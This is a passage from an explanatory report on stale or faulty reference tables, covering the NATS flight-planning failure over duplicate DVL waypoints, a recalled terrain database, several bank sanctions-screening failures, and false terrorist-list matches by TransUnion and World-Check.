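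Two months later, IATA's *Improve the Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2022) described updating as costing very little. The paper, written for an ICAO meeting in Cairo, includes a draft safety advisory for the Middle East. It reports that some operators install updates late or not at all, and recommends that regulators add the subject to their inspections. The two documents seem to disagree on cost, unless the second counts only the price of the file and not the mechanics' time. Neither gives the number of aircraft with outdated data.

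According to Honeywell's *Now Is the Time to Plan Your Mark V-A EGPWS Transition* (2026), the company stopped renewing terrain subscriptions for its Mark V warning system after 30 April 2026, except for operators with an approved plan to replace the unit or retire the aircraft. Honeywell had ended production of the Mark V in 2014 and repairs in 2024. A unit without a subscription may continue to work, but its table will become more outdated as new masts are built.

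### The return from release 623 to release 622

Installing updates promptly has its own risk, because a new release can be worse than the last. In 2021, release 623 of Honeywell's terrain database was missing obstacles. Honeywell asked customers on 3 November to go back to release 622, and on 18 November it issued release 624 with the obstacles restored. The aircraft maker Bombardier recounts the episode in *Database management*, a notice to operators of its business jets.

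Going back to the previous version after a faulty update is called a rollback. The decision can be quick because nobody has to find the cause of the fault or repair the new table first. But a rollback also removes whatever the new release correctly added. An aircraft back on release 622 regained the missing obstacles but lost any mast first listed in release 623. This is usually worthwhile if the faulty release dropped more obstacles than it added, though Bombardier doesn't say how many release 623 dropped or added.

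The corrected release came 15 days after Honeywell's request. An airline that needed a month to update one aircraft type could not have finished the rollback by then, and would have had to load two files into some aircraft in quick succession. Operators that had not yet installed release 623 had nothing to undo. An operator could limit how many aircraft it might have to roll back by loading each release into a few first, but the rest would then get data on new obstacles later.

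A rollback also depends on reaching everyone who has the faulty table. Bombardier used the episode to remind its customers that Honeywell sends its messages to subscribers and that they do not appear on Bombardier's customer portal. An operator whose subscription had lapsed might have kept flying with release 623 without noticing anything wrong.

A comparison of the two releases could have revealed the missing obstacles before any customer received the data. Universal Avionics publishes such comparisons for its airport table. The first entries in its *TAWS Airport Database comparison between Cycle 2604 and 2605* (2026) show that an Algerian airport gained four runway names and lost two. If a similar report for an obstacle table listed hundreds of deletions without matching demolitions, somebody should stop the release.

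### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. The software stopped because the identifier DVL belongs to both Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France. The tables involved had no missing or wrong entries, unlike release 623.

The software, known as FPRSA-R, belongs to NATS, which controls most UK airspace. It extracts the British part of each route and passes it to the controllers' system. For this flight, it had two lists of waypoints. One was the airline's original plan. The other was a longer list from EUROCONTROL, which adds intermediate points. The final investigation report by NATS gives the steps:

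1. The software searched the longer list for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV, and the point where it would leave, SITET.
2. It searched the airline's plan for APSOV, starting at the beginning, and found it.
3. It searched the airline's plan for SITET, starting at the end. SITET was not there, because EUROCONTROL had added it. Airlines do not have to list an exit point, so the designers had provided for this.
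4. It took the next point after SITET on the longer list, ETRAT, and searched for that. ETRAT was not in the airline's plan either.
5. It took the next point, DVL, meaning Deauville. The airline's plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devils Lake.

The British part of the route now began at APSOV and ended in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The software could not extract a route between those points, so it raised a critical error and disconnected itself from the controllers' system.

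The failure required an unusual combination of conditions, six by NATS's count. The search would have ended before it reached DVL if the airline had listed SITET or ETRAT. Because the search ran backwards from the end of the plan, it would have found the right DVL first if the airline had listed Deauville.

Duplicate waypoint names are common. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. International standards require such waypoints to be far apart, and the two in this failure, in North Dakota and Normandy, were about 4,000 nautical miles apart. That distance would help a pilot tell them apart, but it made no difference to software that compared only their names.

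NATS had foreseen the problem, and its design guide described a rule for ignoring duplicate names that occur before a flight enters UK airspace. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left the rule out of the code. Because the rule was in the guide, a tester could have written a flight plan to check it. NATS and the supplier argue that they could not reasonably have tested for such a rare combination, but that applies to tests that try flight plans at random. The panel expected both companies to have confirmed that the code did what the guide described.

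### The backup repeats the search

NATS had a backup in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed. It took over at once, received the same flight plan, carried out the same search and shut itself off too, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The backup ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It could protect NATS against a broken machine or a power cut, which was its main purpose, but not against a mistake in the program. When the panel asked why the backup didn't use different software, NATS replied that developing, integrating and approving a second program would cost too much, and that it reserves this approach for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. A simpler precaution would have been to withhold from the backup any flight plan that had just stopped the primary system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with the panel that, with hindsight,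 the design should have included this precaution.

Restarting the software did not fix the problem. Another system held incoming plans in a queue and removed each one only when FPRSA-R confirmed that it had finished processing it. FPRSA-R never finished processing the Paris plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. After every restart, the queue sent the same plan and the software shut down again. The log recorded the shutdown and a large amount of other data, but did not show which plan was responsible.

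The specialist engineer on call was at home because it was a public holiday. The engineer first tried to help remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. NATS contacted the supplier only after four hours. The supplier took about 30 minutes to find the solution of moving the plan out of the queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it had stopped.

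### What failing closed protected and cost

The software failed closed by shutting down. This prevented it from sending controllers a false route, which might have led them to expect an aircraft in the wrong place. Controllers still had time to respond because their own system stored flight data for the next four hours. Staff updated that data by hand, and NATS restricted departures before the stored data ran out. NATS found no safety incident that day resulting from the failure.

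Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, whereas the software handled around 800 in a busy hour. NATS's preliminary report (2023) estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. According to the CAA, the failure affected over 700,000 people, many for several days. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines.

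The panel did not want the software to pass on the false route, but thought it should have quarantined the unreadable plan, setting it aside for a person while the rest continued. NATS objected that the program could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages may amend earlier ones, so a missing plan could corrupt its own updates. Both difficulties are real, but neither seems to justify stopping every flight plan at the first error. The software could have set aside one plan together with its updates, and shut down if several failed in a row.

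New test results that NATS sent the CAA in July 2024 strengthened the case for quarantine. The original 2018 version of the software also lacked the rule about duplicate names, but it had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical route, sent the plan to a person and carried on with the others. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021 to accommodate a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check, which NATS had not known about.

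The new results also weaken two of NATS's arguments. NATS had noted that the software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without this failure, but many of those went through the earlier version, which would have kept running. In its preliminary report, NATS had also called it "certain" that nobody had filed such a plan before, but a similar plan before 2021 could have gone to manual processing without stopping anything. A regression test that gave both versions some deliberately impossible routes would probably have revealed the missing check before the new version went live.

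NATS first added a filter to keep similar flight plans away from the software, then corrected the code three weeks after the failure. The CAA committed to working with NATS so that the software would also keep running after unforeseen errors. NATS plans to replace the software in 2030, 15 years later than an earlier target.

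## Two banks that screened against partial or old sanctions lists

Financial sanctions normally apply to a newly listed name as soon as the government publishes it, so a bank still using yesterday's list is already out of date. Aviation authorities announce a change to an air route at least 28 days before it takes effect, but governments cannot give advance notice of a freeze, because anyone who knew about it could move the money first.

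A sanctions list is a table of the people, companies and ships that a government or the United Nations has placed under sanctions. The usual sanction is an asset freeze, which forbids banks to move a listed person's money or make money available to them. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main American list. Britain had two overlapping lists until January 2026. The Foreign Office published one, and the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) published the other, the Consolidated List. Since June 2022, OFSI has been able to fine firms that did not know or suspect they were breaking the rules (Firth and O'Connor, 2026, *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions*).

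### How a bank looks for listed customers

For sanctions screening, a bank's software should compare each new customer's name and details with the list, and check existing customers again when the list changes. It also checks the parties to payments. A name can be spelled several ways, so the software looks for near matches as well as exact ones. When it finds a match, it raises an alert, and a member of staff compares other details, such as the date of birth.

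Almost all of these alerts are false alarms, and some have seriously harmed innocent people, including those whom TransUnion and World-Check wrongly flagged. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the British firms that told the regulator they rescreen their customers had found no true match since 2022.

Screening software that requires too close a match will miss people who are on the list. A person on the UK list opened an account at Bank of Scotland with a British passport that spelt their name differently. The software raised no alert, and the bank processed 24 payments to or from the account, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty for breach of financial sanctions*. OFSI fined the bank £160,000. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) now advises firms to ask whether their software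 can handle variant spellings.

Citibank's London branch had a similar problem with the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot. The British list named the company as "Sovcomflot", while the bank's customer records used "PAO Sovcomflot", with the Russian abbreviation for a public company. Both were correct, but the software treated them as different names and raised no alert. The bank also missed payments to Russian banks because the payment messages identified those banks only by their codes, which were still missing from some entries in its internal list. It processed 165 such payments, worth about £729,000. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes these cases and explains the £4.7 million fine for these and other breaches, most of them in 2022.

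### Starling's 39 names

Starling, a British app-based bank, had a more basic fault. The Consolidated List was complete, but from 20 July 2017 a wrong setting made the bank's software compare individual customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. They were 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or 1.3%.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out how long the fault lasted and how many chances there were to find it:

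| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | The faulty setting takes effect |
| November 2018 | An internal audit reports several significant gaps in Starling's controls against financial crime |
| 11 March 2021 | The FCA writes to Starling about its sanctions screening |
| 24 February 2022 | The FCA reminds thousands of firms, including Starling, to test their screening |
| 1 July 2022 | Start of a period with no sanctions alerts for individual customers |
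| 30 January 2023 | An internal review finds the fault |
| 10 February 2023 | Starling corrects and tests the setting, and restarts screening |

The FCA's letter of March 2021 came close to describing the fault. According to its policy, Starling screened against British, EU, UN and American lists, but the FCA pointed out that in practice it screened customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge, but had given little reason for accepting it. The FCA asked Starling to make the policy match its practice and to consider screening against more lists.

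Nearly 23 months later, the internal review called the same behaviour a misconfiguration. The FCA does not explain why the bank apparently defended the restriction in 2021 but considered it a mistake in 2023. Perhaps the people who answered the regulator assumed the setting was deliberate, and nobody asked the engineers. The letter treated the matter mainly as one of policy, so the bank could respond by editing a document without looking at the software. Checking how many of the 3,088 names the software was using would have made the problem obvious.

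Starling also had no formal method for testing its screening, at launch or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. It could have run a simple known-answer test by creating a fictitious customer with the name and birth date of a listed person and checking whether an alert appeared. If the tester had picked the person at random, the test would have had almost a 99% chance of revealing the fault, because the system was not using 3,049 of the 3,088 names. The test would have missed the fault only if the tester chose one of the other 39, which is more likely if a British bank's staff pick a famous name from the British news.

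The list the software used was also out of date much of the time. Starling rescreened its customers every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was much smaller. It screened new customers only after opening their accounts.

### Seven months without an alert

Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, Starling's software raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers, though it should have screened them about 15 times. The bank had around 3.5 million active customers, and governments had been adding Russian names to their lists since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

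Most banks never find a sanctioned customer, so a month with no confirmed matches gives a manager no reason to worry. The number of false alarms is more informative. A working checker that screens millions of customers will regularly flag people who share all or most of a name with somebody on the list. If even these alerts stop, the checker has probably stopped working. A bank can use its normal number of alerts to calculate how unlikely it is to get none, as in the worked example of a guardrail's table. But Starling collected no figures on the number of its sanctions alerts, so it couldn't make this calculation.

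Starling used the corrected software to rescreen its 3.5 million customers between 10 and 24 February 2023. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers, which may be what a normal count looks like. Staff had to review every alert. The FCA gives no breakdown of the results, but Starling found that at least one listed person had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

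The figures also suggest that the faulty setting does not fully explain the lack of alerts. If alerts were spread evenly across the listed names, the 39 names would account for about 600 of the 48,000 alerts. Staff would have dealt with many of those in earlier years, but a growing bank should still have had a few new alerts in seven months. The setting had also been wrong for five years before July 2022. The FCA attributes the lack of alerts to the setting but does not explain why the alerts stopped in July 2022.

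Counting alerts would therefore have revealed the fault in 2022, but perhaps not in 2017. Like the hospital rules that were faulty from the start, Starling's checker had never produced a normal number of alerts, so somebody would have had to compare its alert rate with another bank's.

### Starling's repairs and its fine

Starling began screening customers every day instead of every 14 days. It also introduced regular tests of its settings, reports on the number and trend of alerts, and version control for the lists. Outside testers judged its customer screening effective in November 2023 and its payment screening effective in March 2024.

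Starling also changed its system so that earlier dismissals of alerts would not hide a match after an update to the list. When staff dismiss an alert because a customer only shares a name with a listed person, the software can store the decision so that the same alert does not return every day. But the government may later add a second person with a similar name, or correct a listed birth date so that it matches the customer's.

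Starling also had to re-examine its payments, because it had not screened all its international payments and had used a tool designed for customers, not payments. It reviewed 3,988,143 payments made between May 2017 and November 2023. The review raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and Starling found and reported a number of potential breaches. The review took 16 months, ending in September 2024. This was many times as long as it took to correct the original setting, because a bank that has run a faulty checker for years also has to recheck everything the checker passed.

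The fine of £28,959,426 was not only for the sanctions failures. In September 2021 Starling had agreed with the FCA not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. It then opened 54,359 of them, for 49,183 customers. The consultants who investigated found that the engineers responsible for changing the software had not been told about the restriction. The FCA penalised this breach and the inadequate controls, particularly those on sanctions, with a single fine:

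| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 15% of Starling's revenue during the breaches | £167.9 million |
| Reduced by the FCA to a proportionate figure | £40 million |
| After a 30% discount for settling early | £28 million |
| Income from the forbidden high-risk accounts, with interest | £959,426 |
| Total | £28,959,426 |

Only the £959,426 is clearly for one of the two grounds, the high-risk accounts. The FCA did not divide the other £28 million between them, so it would be wrong to describe the whole fine as a penalty for screening against 39 names. In its press statement, however, the FCA mentioned the sanctions controls first and called them "shockingly lax".

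Old data also contributed to the other ground. Starling had a control to keep out people it had removed as customers over financial crime, but the control had not updated correctly, and 294 of them opened new accounts. Starling discovered the problem in July 2022 and corrected it within a day.

### Six hours at MidFirst Bank

MidFirst, an American bank, screened against the whole list but did so too rarely. It believed that its screening vendor compared every customer with the latest list every day. Each day the vendor screened only new customers and those who had changed certain details, such as a name or address. It screened the rest once a month. MidFirst also ran its own monthly screening, but in October 2020 both checks ran on the same day. Running one of them at another point in the month would have shortened the longest possible delay at no extra cost.

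At 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020, OFAC added two of MidFirst's customers to its list under sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. OFAC (2022) gives the times and amounts of the payments that followed:

| Period | Payments | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September, 2:00 to 5:48 p.m. | 5 | $604,000.00 |
| 22 September to 5 October | 29 | $9,879.02 |

The vendor reported the two names on 5 October, and MidFirst promptly blocked the accounts. By then, 98% of the value had already moved two weeks earlier. Two of the first day's payments, totaling $400,000, were transfers between one customer's own accounts at MidFirst, so this money did not leave the bank that day. Without them, the first afternoon still accounts for $204,000 of the remaining $214,000 or so, or 95%.

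Screening every customer every night, as MidFirst wrongly thought its vendor did, would have stopped little of the money. The check on the night of 21 September would have found both names and could have stopped the 29 later payments, which made up 85% of the forbidden payments but less than 2% of their value. The five large payments had gone through hours earlier.

### How fresh a list has to be

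If a bank rescreens at regular intervals, a person whom the government lists at a random moment will wait half an interval on average for the next check, and a whole interval at worst:

| Rescreening | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, as at MidFirst | 15 days | 30 days |
| Every 14 days, as at Starling | 7 days | 14 days |
| Every night | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

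The first payment at MidFirst came 84 minutes after the listing, and the last of the five came after five hours and 12 minutes. An hourly check might have stopped all five if staff could review the alert and block the accounts in the remaining time. A check every four hours would probably have stopped only some of them.

The right interval therefore depends on how quickly the listed person can act, which has little to do with how often the list changes. Even if a list changed only once a year, the bank would still need the new edition within the hour. A bank can do this without hourly screening if it checks all customers whenever a new edition comes out. MidFirst began doing this in November 2020, using a manual process that notified it of each change. A bank could also compare the sender of any large payment with the latest list just before the money leaves, which is far less work than rescreening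 every customer.

Loading a list quickly helps only if someone reviews the alerts. Citibank's London branch processed 242 forbidden payments, worth about £5.9 million, for companies that a listed Russian owned or controlled. About £4.3 million moved within 24 hours of the listing, and the rest over several weeks, partly because alerts were stuck in a queue for manual review. To cope with the volume, the bank relaxed its instructions in May 2022. Until then, staff who passed a case to the team that made the final decision had to request a restriction on any account with a possible link to a listed person. Afterwards, they did not have to request one unless there was evidence that a listed person owned at least half of the company. In effect, the bank switched from failing closed to failing open while its queue was longest. OFSI considers that this made accounts more likely to be left unrestricted,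 and for longer.

A nightly check may be enough to satisfy a regulator. OFAC told banks to choose a screening frequency that suits their own risks, and counted it in MidFirst's favour that nearly all the money had moved within hours of the listing. It gave MidFirst a finding of violation, which is a public reprimand without a fine. In Britain, Firth and O'Connor see some tolerance of isolated failures on the day of a listing, if those failures do not point to wider problems. But a nightly check is too slow if the purpose is to freeze the money, because moving funds out soon after a listing is a common pattern in the breach reports the FCA has received.

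The FCA also found firms that relied heavily on screening vendors without adequately checking what those vendors did. MidFirst could have discovered its misunderstanding by asking its vendor when it had last checked a particular long-standing customer against the list. A test with a fictitious new customer would have been misleading, because the vendor did screen new customers daily.

### The old British list that stayed online

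On 28 January 2026 the British government stopped updating OFSI's Consolidated List, which Starling had been using, and made the Foreign Office's UK Sanctions List the only official source. The government wanted to simplify checks because firms had complained about duplicated work. But a bank that kept screening against the Consolidated List could now be using an old list without noticing.

The old file did not disappear. It remains available for reference, as the government's guidance, *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*, explains. The page OFSI's *Financial sanctions targets* has a notice that the list has closed, followed by links to the file in six formats, including two that programs commonly read. A person who opens the page will see the notice, but a program that downloads the file directly from a stored address won't. Suppose a bank forgot to change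 that address:

1. Every night the program requests the file. The file is still there, so the server returns it in the normal way.
2. The program checks that the file is complete and has the expected columns. It passes, because nothing has damaged it.
3. The program loads the names and records a successful update with that day's date.
4. The screening software goes on raising alerts about customers who resemble the older names.

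No step produces an error. The date in the log shows when the program last fetched the file, not when the government last changed it. The firing rate could have revealed the fault at Starling, but it would not here, because thousands of old names would still produce false alarms. A known-answer test would also pass if it used somebody listed before 28 January. The bank would miss only people listed later, and it would keep flagging anyone the government had since removed.

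The fault resembles the one in the amiodarone alert, which kept working for a while for patients with the old drug code. A bank could detect it by looking up each newly listed name in its own system soon after the government announces the listing. The government offers email notices of changes, so the bank would know when to run this test. An automatic alarm for a file that has not changed in several weeks would also help, though it could go off by mistake if the government had made no changes in that time.

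The identifiers changed as well. Each person on the old list had a number called an OFSI Group ID. People listed since 28 January have only a "Unique ID" from the UK Sanctions List, while older entries keep both. A bank could therefore switch to the right file and still lose the new names if its software is built around the old number. The result depends on how the programmers treat an empty field:

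- If the software rejects the whole file, staff will notice the error and fix it, though the bank will have an old list in the meantime.
- If it skips rows without a Group ID, it will load every old name and no new one.
- If it treats all the empty fields as the same identifier, each new person may overwrite the one before, leaving only the last.
- If it stores dismissed alerts by Group ID, a decision that a customer is not one new person could suppress alerts about all the others.

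The government gave firms time to prepare. It first published the guidance in October 2025, held a webinar in December and sent a reminder two weeks before the change, in a bulletin from the three government bodies responsible for sanctions (FCDO, OFSI and OTSI, 2026). In its *Sanctions Notice* (GFSC, 2026), Guernsey's financial regulator warned that systems relying on the old file or the Group ID would need an update. Eight days after the old list closed, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales told law firms to replace their links, in its *UK sanctions screening update* (SRA, 2026).

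These messages help only if someone reads them, and a forgotten program keeps running unattended. The government could have moved the old file to a new address marked as an archive, so that programs still requesting it at the old address received an error. This would not have protected every bank, because some software keeps its previous copy when a download fails, but it would have left a failed update in the log for somebody to find. OFSI chose a better compromise for the old search tool, which still works but shows users a notice that it covers only listings up to 28 January 2026.

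No missed payment caused by the change appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that all went well, because breaches can take a long time to come to light. Firms first have to identify a potential breach, and in 2025 they then took an average of 116 days to report it, according to the FCA. Penalties take longer. In two cases that OFSI settled in 2026, the penalty notice came about three years after the firm's own disclosure, according to Firth and O'Connor. Outdated or poorly maintained lists were already among the common causes of reported breaches before any effects of the change could be known.

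### Companies that no list names

A bank with a complete, current list and perfect matching can still miss a sanctioned company, because the law covers companies that the list does not name. In Britain, an asset freeze extends to any entity that a listed person owns or controls. OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?* therefore advises firms to screen a company's owners as well as the company.

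Deutsche Bank's London branch had this problem in the summer of 2022. It processed two payments, worth £635,618.75 in total, to Okko, a company wholly owned by the listed Russian company JSC New Opportunities. Okko's previous majority owner had sold it after being listed, according to the news site FIN. Britain then listed JSC New Opportunities too, on 29 June 2022. The bank processed the first payment that day and the second nearly a month later. OFSI's *DB Penalty Notice* (2026) records a fine of £165,000.

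The bank had screened Okko and found nothing. According to an OFSI statement in the trade publication AML Intelligence (2026), the lists from the bank's vendor had no information on who owned Okko. The bank needed a second reference table, of company ownership, and that table had no row for Okko. An outdated row could also have caused errors. One that still named the first owner after the sale would have caused a false alarm, and one that recorded the sale but not the buyer's sanctions listing would have let the payments through.

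The first payment raises the same problem of speed as the MidFirst case. The second is harder to excuse, because the bank had almost a month to connect the company with its newly listed owner. Firth and O'Connor report that the second payment was a significant reason the penalty also covered the first.

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, US sanctions cover any company in which listed persons together own at least half. If one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, their combined 55% brings the company under sanctions even though neither has a majority. A bank that looked only for a listed majority owner would wrongly clear the company. No official list names every such company, and shares can change hands without the government publishing anything.

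Banks can buy ownership data, but it depends on company registers and other sources that may be late, incomplete or deliberately misleading. Control, which also counts in Britain, is harder to record in a table, since a person may control a company through relatives or private agreements. Even when the information is available, someone has to trace the links. At Citibank, an employee whose job was to find accounts linked to listed majority owners missed some of one owner's subsidiaries, and another employee misjudged the ownership and control of a different company.

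In September 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on the department's Entity List, and the new affiliates rule would extend that requirement to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule also covers chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the rule restricts all three, even though the listed company indirectly owns only a quarter of the third.

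The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The department suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of an agreement between the United States and China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The suspension applied to all countries and was due to end on 9 November 2026. In November 2026 the department extended it to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule is therefore not in force in early December 2026, but will return in January unless the department acts again.

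If the rule returns, the number of companies that exporters have to treat as restricted may rise sharply overnight without any change to the names on the Entity List. An exporter that checks only for changes to the list would miss the new restrictions. It would need ownership data loaded in advance and a setting that applies the rule from the right date.

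## People wrongly flagged by TransUnion and World-Check

A doctor who sees a pointless drug alert from hospital software usually knows the patient and can override it. In financial screening, a lender or bank sees the alert, but the person it concerns, who is the only one who knows it is wrong, may never hear of it. A false alarm can therefore last as long as a missed alert.

### Sergio Ramirez at the car dealer

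In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check on the couple, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit reporting agencies. An alert on the report's first page stated that his name matched one in OFAC's database.

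TransUnion had sold these alerts as an extra since 2002. TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020), which reprints the federal appeals court's ruling in the case, explains that software from a vendor, Accuity, compared a customer's first and last names with those on the OFAC list. The software reported a match if the names were the same or similar. For all other data, including bankruptcies, TransUnion also checked at least one more detail, such as an address or birth date.

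The list was correct, and the report contained enough information to show that the match was wrong:

| Person | Name | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 |
| On the OFAC list | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | 1951 |
| On the OFAC list | Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera | 1964 |

The salesman refused to look into it further. The trial documents in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2021) include another OFAC check from the same day, in the dealer's name, that found no match. Ramirez's wife eventually bought the car in her own name.

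Ramirez called the Treasury, which referred him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. He asked for a copy, and TransUnion sent one that omitted the alert. It then sent a separate letter that named the two listed men but did not explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he was worried about what the match might lead to. On a lawyer's advice, he wrote to TransUnion on 16 March, and six days later the company replied that it had removed the alert.

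TransUnion handled such disputes by adding the person's name to a file of names to exclude from screening. Excluding a name can hide a listed person who shares it, a risk that Starling's dismissed alerts also carried. TransUnion's staff were planning a narrower method in 2011.

### The warnings before Ramirez

TransUnion had known about the problem for years. In 2005 a false alert delayed another customer, Sandra Cortez, for hours at a car dealer. The software had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a listed Colombian 27 years younger. Cortez sued and won, and in August 2010 an appeals court upheld the verdict, noting that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. Two months later, OFAC's director warned the company that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent customers.

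TransUnion began to call each match a "potential match" and tightened the matching, which reduced the share of false matches from about 5% to about 0.5%. On 9 February 2011, Accuity also stopped supplying alternative first names, such as Bob for Robert. This did not help Ramirez 18 days later, because his first name and surname exactly matched those of the listed men. TransUnion had asked Accuity for further improvements that were supposed to make it possible to compare birth dates, but they did not arrive until 2013.

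In the summer of 2011, TransUnion's staff drafted a rule that would discard a match if the birth years were more than ten years apart or if any part of the two names conflicted. Either condition would have cleared Ramirez, since the listed man closer to him in age was still 12 years older and neither listed man had a middle name beginning with L. The birth-year condition would also have cleared Cortez.

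### 8,185 people in one lawsuit

In 2012 Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had asked TransUnion for their own report between January and July 2011 and received the same kind of letter. The class had 8,185 members. It excluded people who never asked for a report, so TransUnion probably flagged many more people in those months. The company had no data showing that any of the alerts it sold was correct.

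A jury awarded about $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class could not sue. According to Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the court accepted that 1,853 members had suffered a concrete harm because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during those seven months. For the other 6,332, or 77%, the alert had stayed in the company's files, which the majority did not consider a concrete harm. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that every member could sue because TransUnion had violated their legal rights.

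The two sides later settled for $9 million, or more than $2,200 for each eligible person, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re* (2022). Members of the larger group could also claim if they showed that a third party had received their alert, and 147 of them did, so the agreed figure of 1,853 was somewhat too low.

After the ruling, people in the United States can generally claim damages in federal court for a false match only once a business has received it. A lawsuit can compensate someone in Ramirez's position, but it comes too late to prevent the refusal.

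### Why almost every match is false

Very few people are on a sanctions list, so even a fairly accurate checker will mostly flag people who are not. Suppose that a million people apply for loans and ten of them are on the list. The share of alerts that are correct is:

correct share = listed people flagged ÷ (listed people flagged + innocent people flagged)

Loose matching, which accepts many spellings, finds nine of the ten listed people in this example but also flags 5% of the innocent applicants. Strict matching flags 0.5% of the innocent applicants but finds only six of the ten listed people, because the others have spelt their names differently. A third method starts with loose matching, then discards any match whose birth year is more than two years from the one on the list. If the applicants' ages are spread evenly over 50 years, this five-year window clears about nine in ten of the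 innocent people that loose matching flagged.

| Method | Listed people found | Innocent people flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, name only | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,557 |
| Strict, name only | 6 | 5,000 | 1 in 834 |
| Loose, with birth year | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 557 |

Strict matching spares 45,000 innocent people but misses three more listed ones. Checking the birth year spares just as many without missing anyone, if the list has accurate birth dates. Some entries have no birth date, and others have a wrong one. TransUnion's analysts at first advised against using birth dates because they found no rule that would remove only false matches.

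Even with birth years, more than 99.8% of the alerts in the example are false. For half its alerts to be correct, a checker that found all ten listed people could flag only ten innocent people out of the million. Such an alert is a good reason to check someone's passport, but it is very weak evidence that they are on the list.

TransUnion similarly told OFAC in its defence that lenders were supposed to compare the full list entry with what they knew about the customer, and that its contracts forbade them to refuse anyone because of an alert alone. But a dealer risked a heavy fine for selling a car to a listed person, and only a lost sale for turning away an innocent customer. The contract did little to change that, and the salesman ignored the birth dates in front of him.

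Lenders also had reasons to want loose matching. According to TransUnion's letter, some of their auditors and examiners expected more alerts, and some lenders had made clear that exact matching would not satisfy their regulators. Exact matching does miss people, as Bank of Scotland found when a listed customer's name was spelled differently on their passport. The pressure from bank examiners conflicted with OFAC's request that TransUnion produce fewer false alarms.

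Matching by name alone also affects some groups more than others. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, cites census figures showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic Americans, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white Americans. A Hispanic customer is therefore more likely to share a surname with a listed person, particularly if the list contains many Latin American names. The CFPB found similar clustering among Asian and Black Americans.

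### Finsbury Park Mosque in the wrong category

The World-Check entry for Finsbury Park Mosque in London was about the right organisation but was wrong, so better matching would not have helped the mosque. World-Check, which Thomson Reuters owned at the time, is a subscription database that banks use to assess customers. The compilers of such databases read public sources, including sanctions lists, court records and news reports. They write a profile of each person or organisation that seems to pose a risk and assign it to a category, such as "Terrorism". A government must formally decide to add a name to its sanctions list, but a profile in a commercial database may reflect only what an employee concluded from old newspaper articles.

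The law firm Brett Wilson (2017) mentions reports that World-Check had more than 2.5 million profiles and added 25,000 a month. To reread every profile once a year, staff would have had to reread about 10,000 each working day and write about 1,200 new ones. A spokesman told IBTimes UK that Thomson Reuters reviewed all profiles "on an ongoing basis". The same article mentions a newspaper report of a nine-month-old baby who was in the database because her father, a minor British royal, counted as a "politically exposed person".

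The mosque was once notorious for extremism, but its managers have run it lawfully since 2005, according to the media-law blog Inforrm (2017). World-Check nevertheless placed the charity that runs the mosque in its terrorism category, relying on press reports and allegations from many years earlier. The mosque's name and building were the same, but the charity dates from 2010, after those claims were made. As with a stale entry, checking the profile against its original sources would not have revealed the mistake, because someone also had to check who now ran the mosque.

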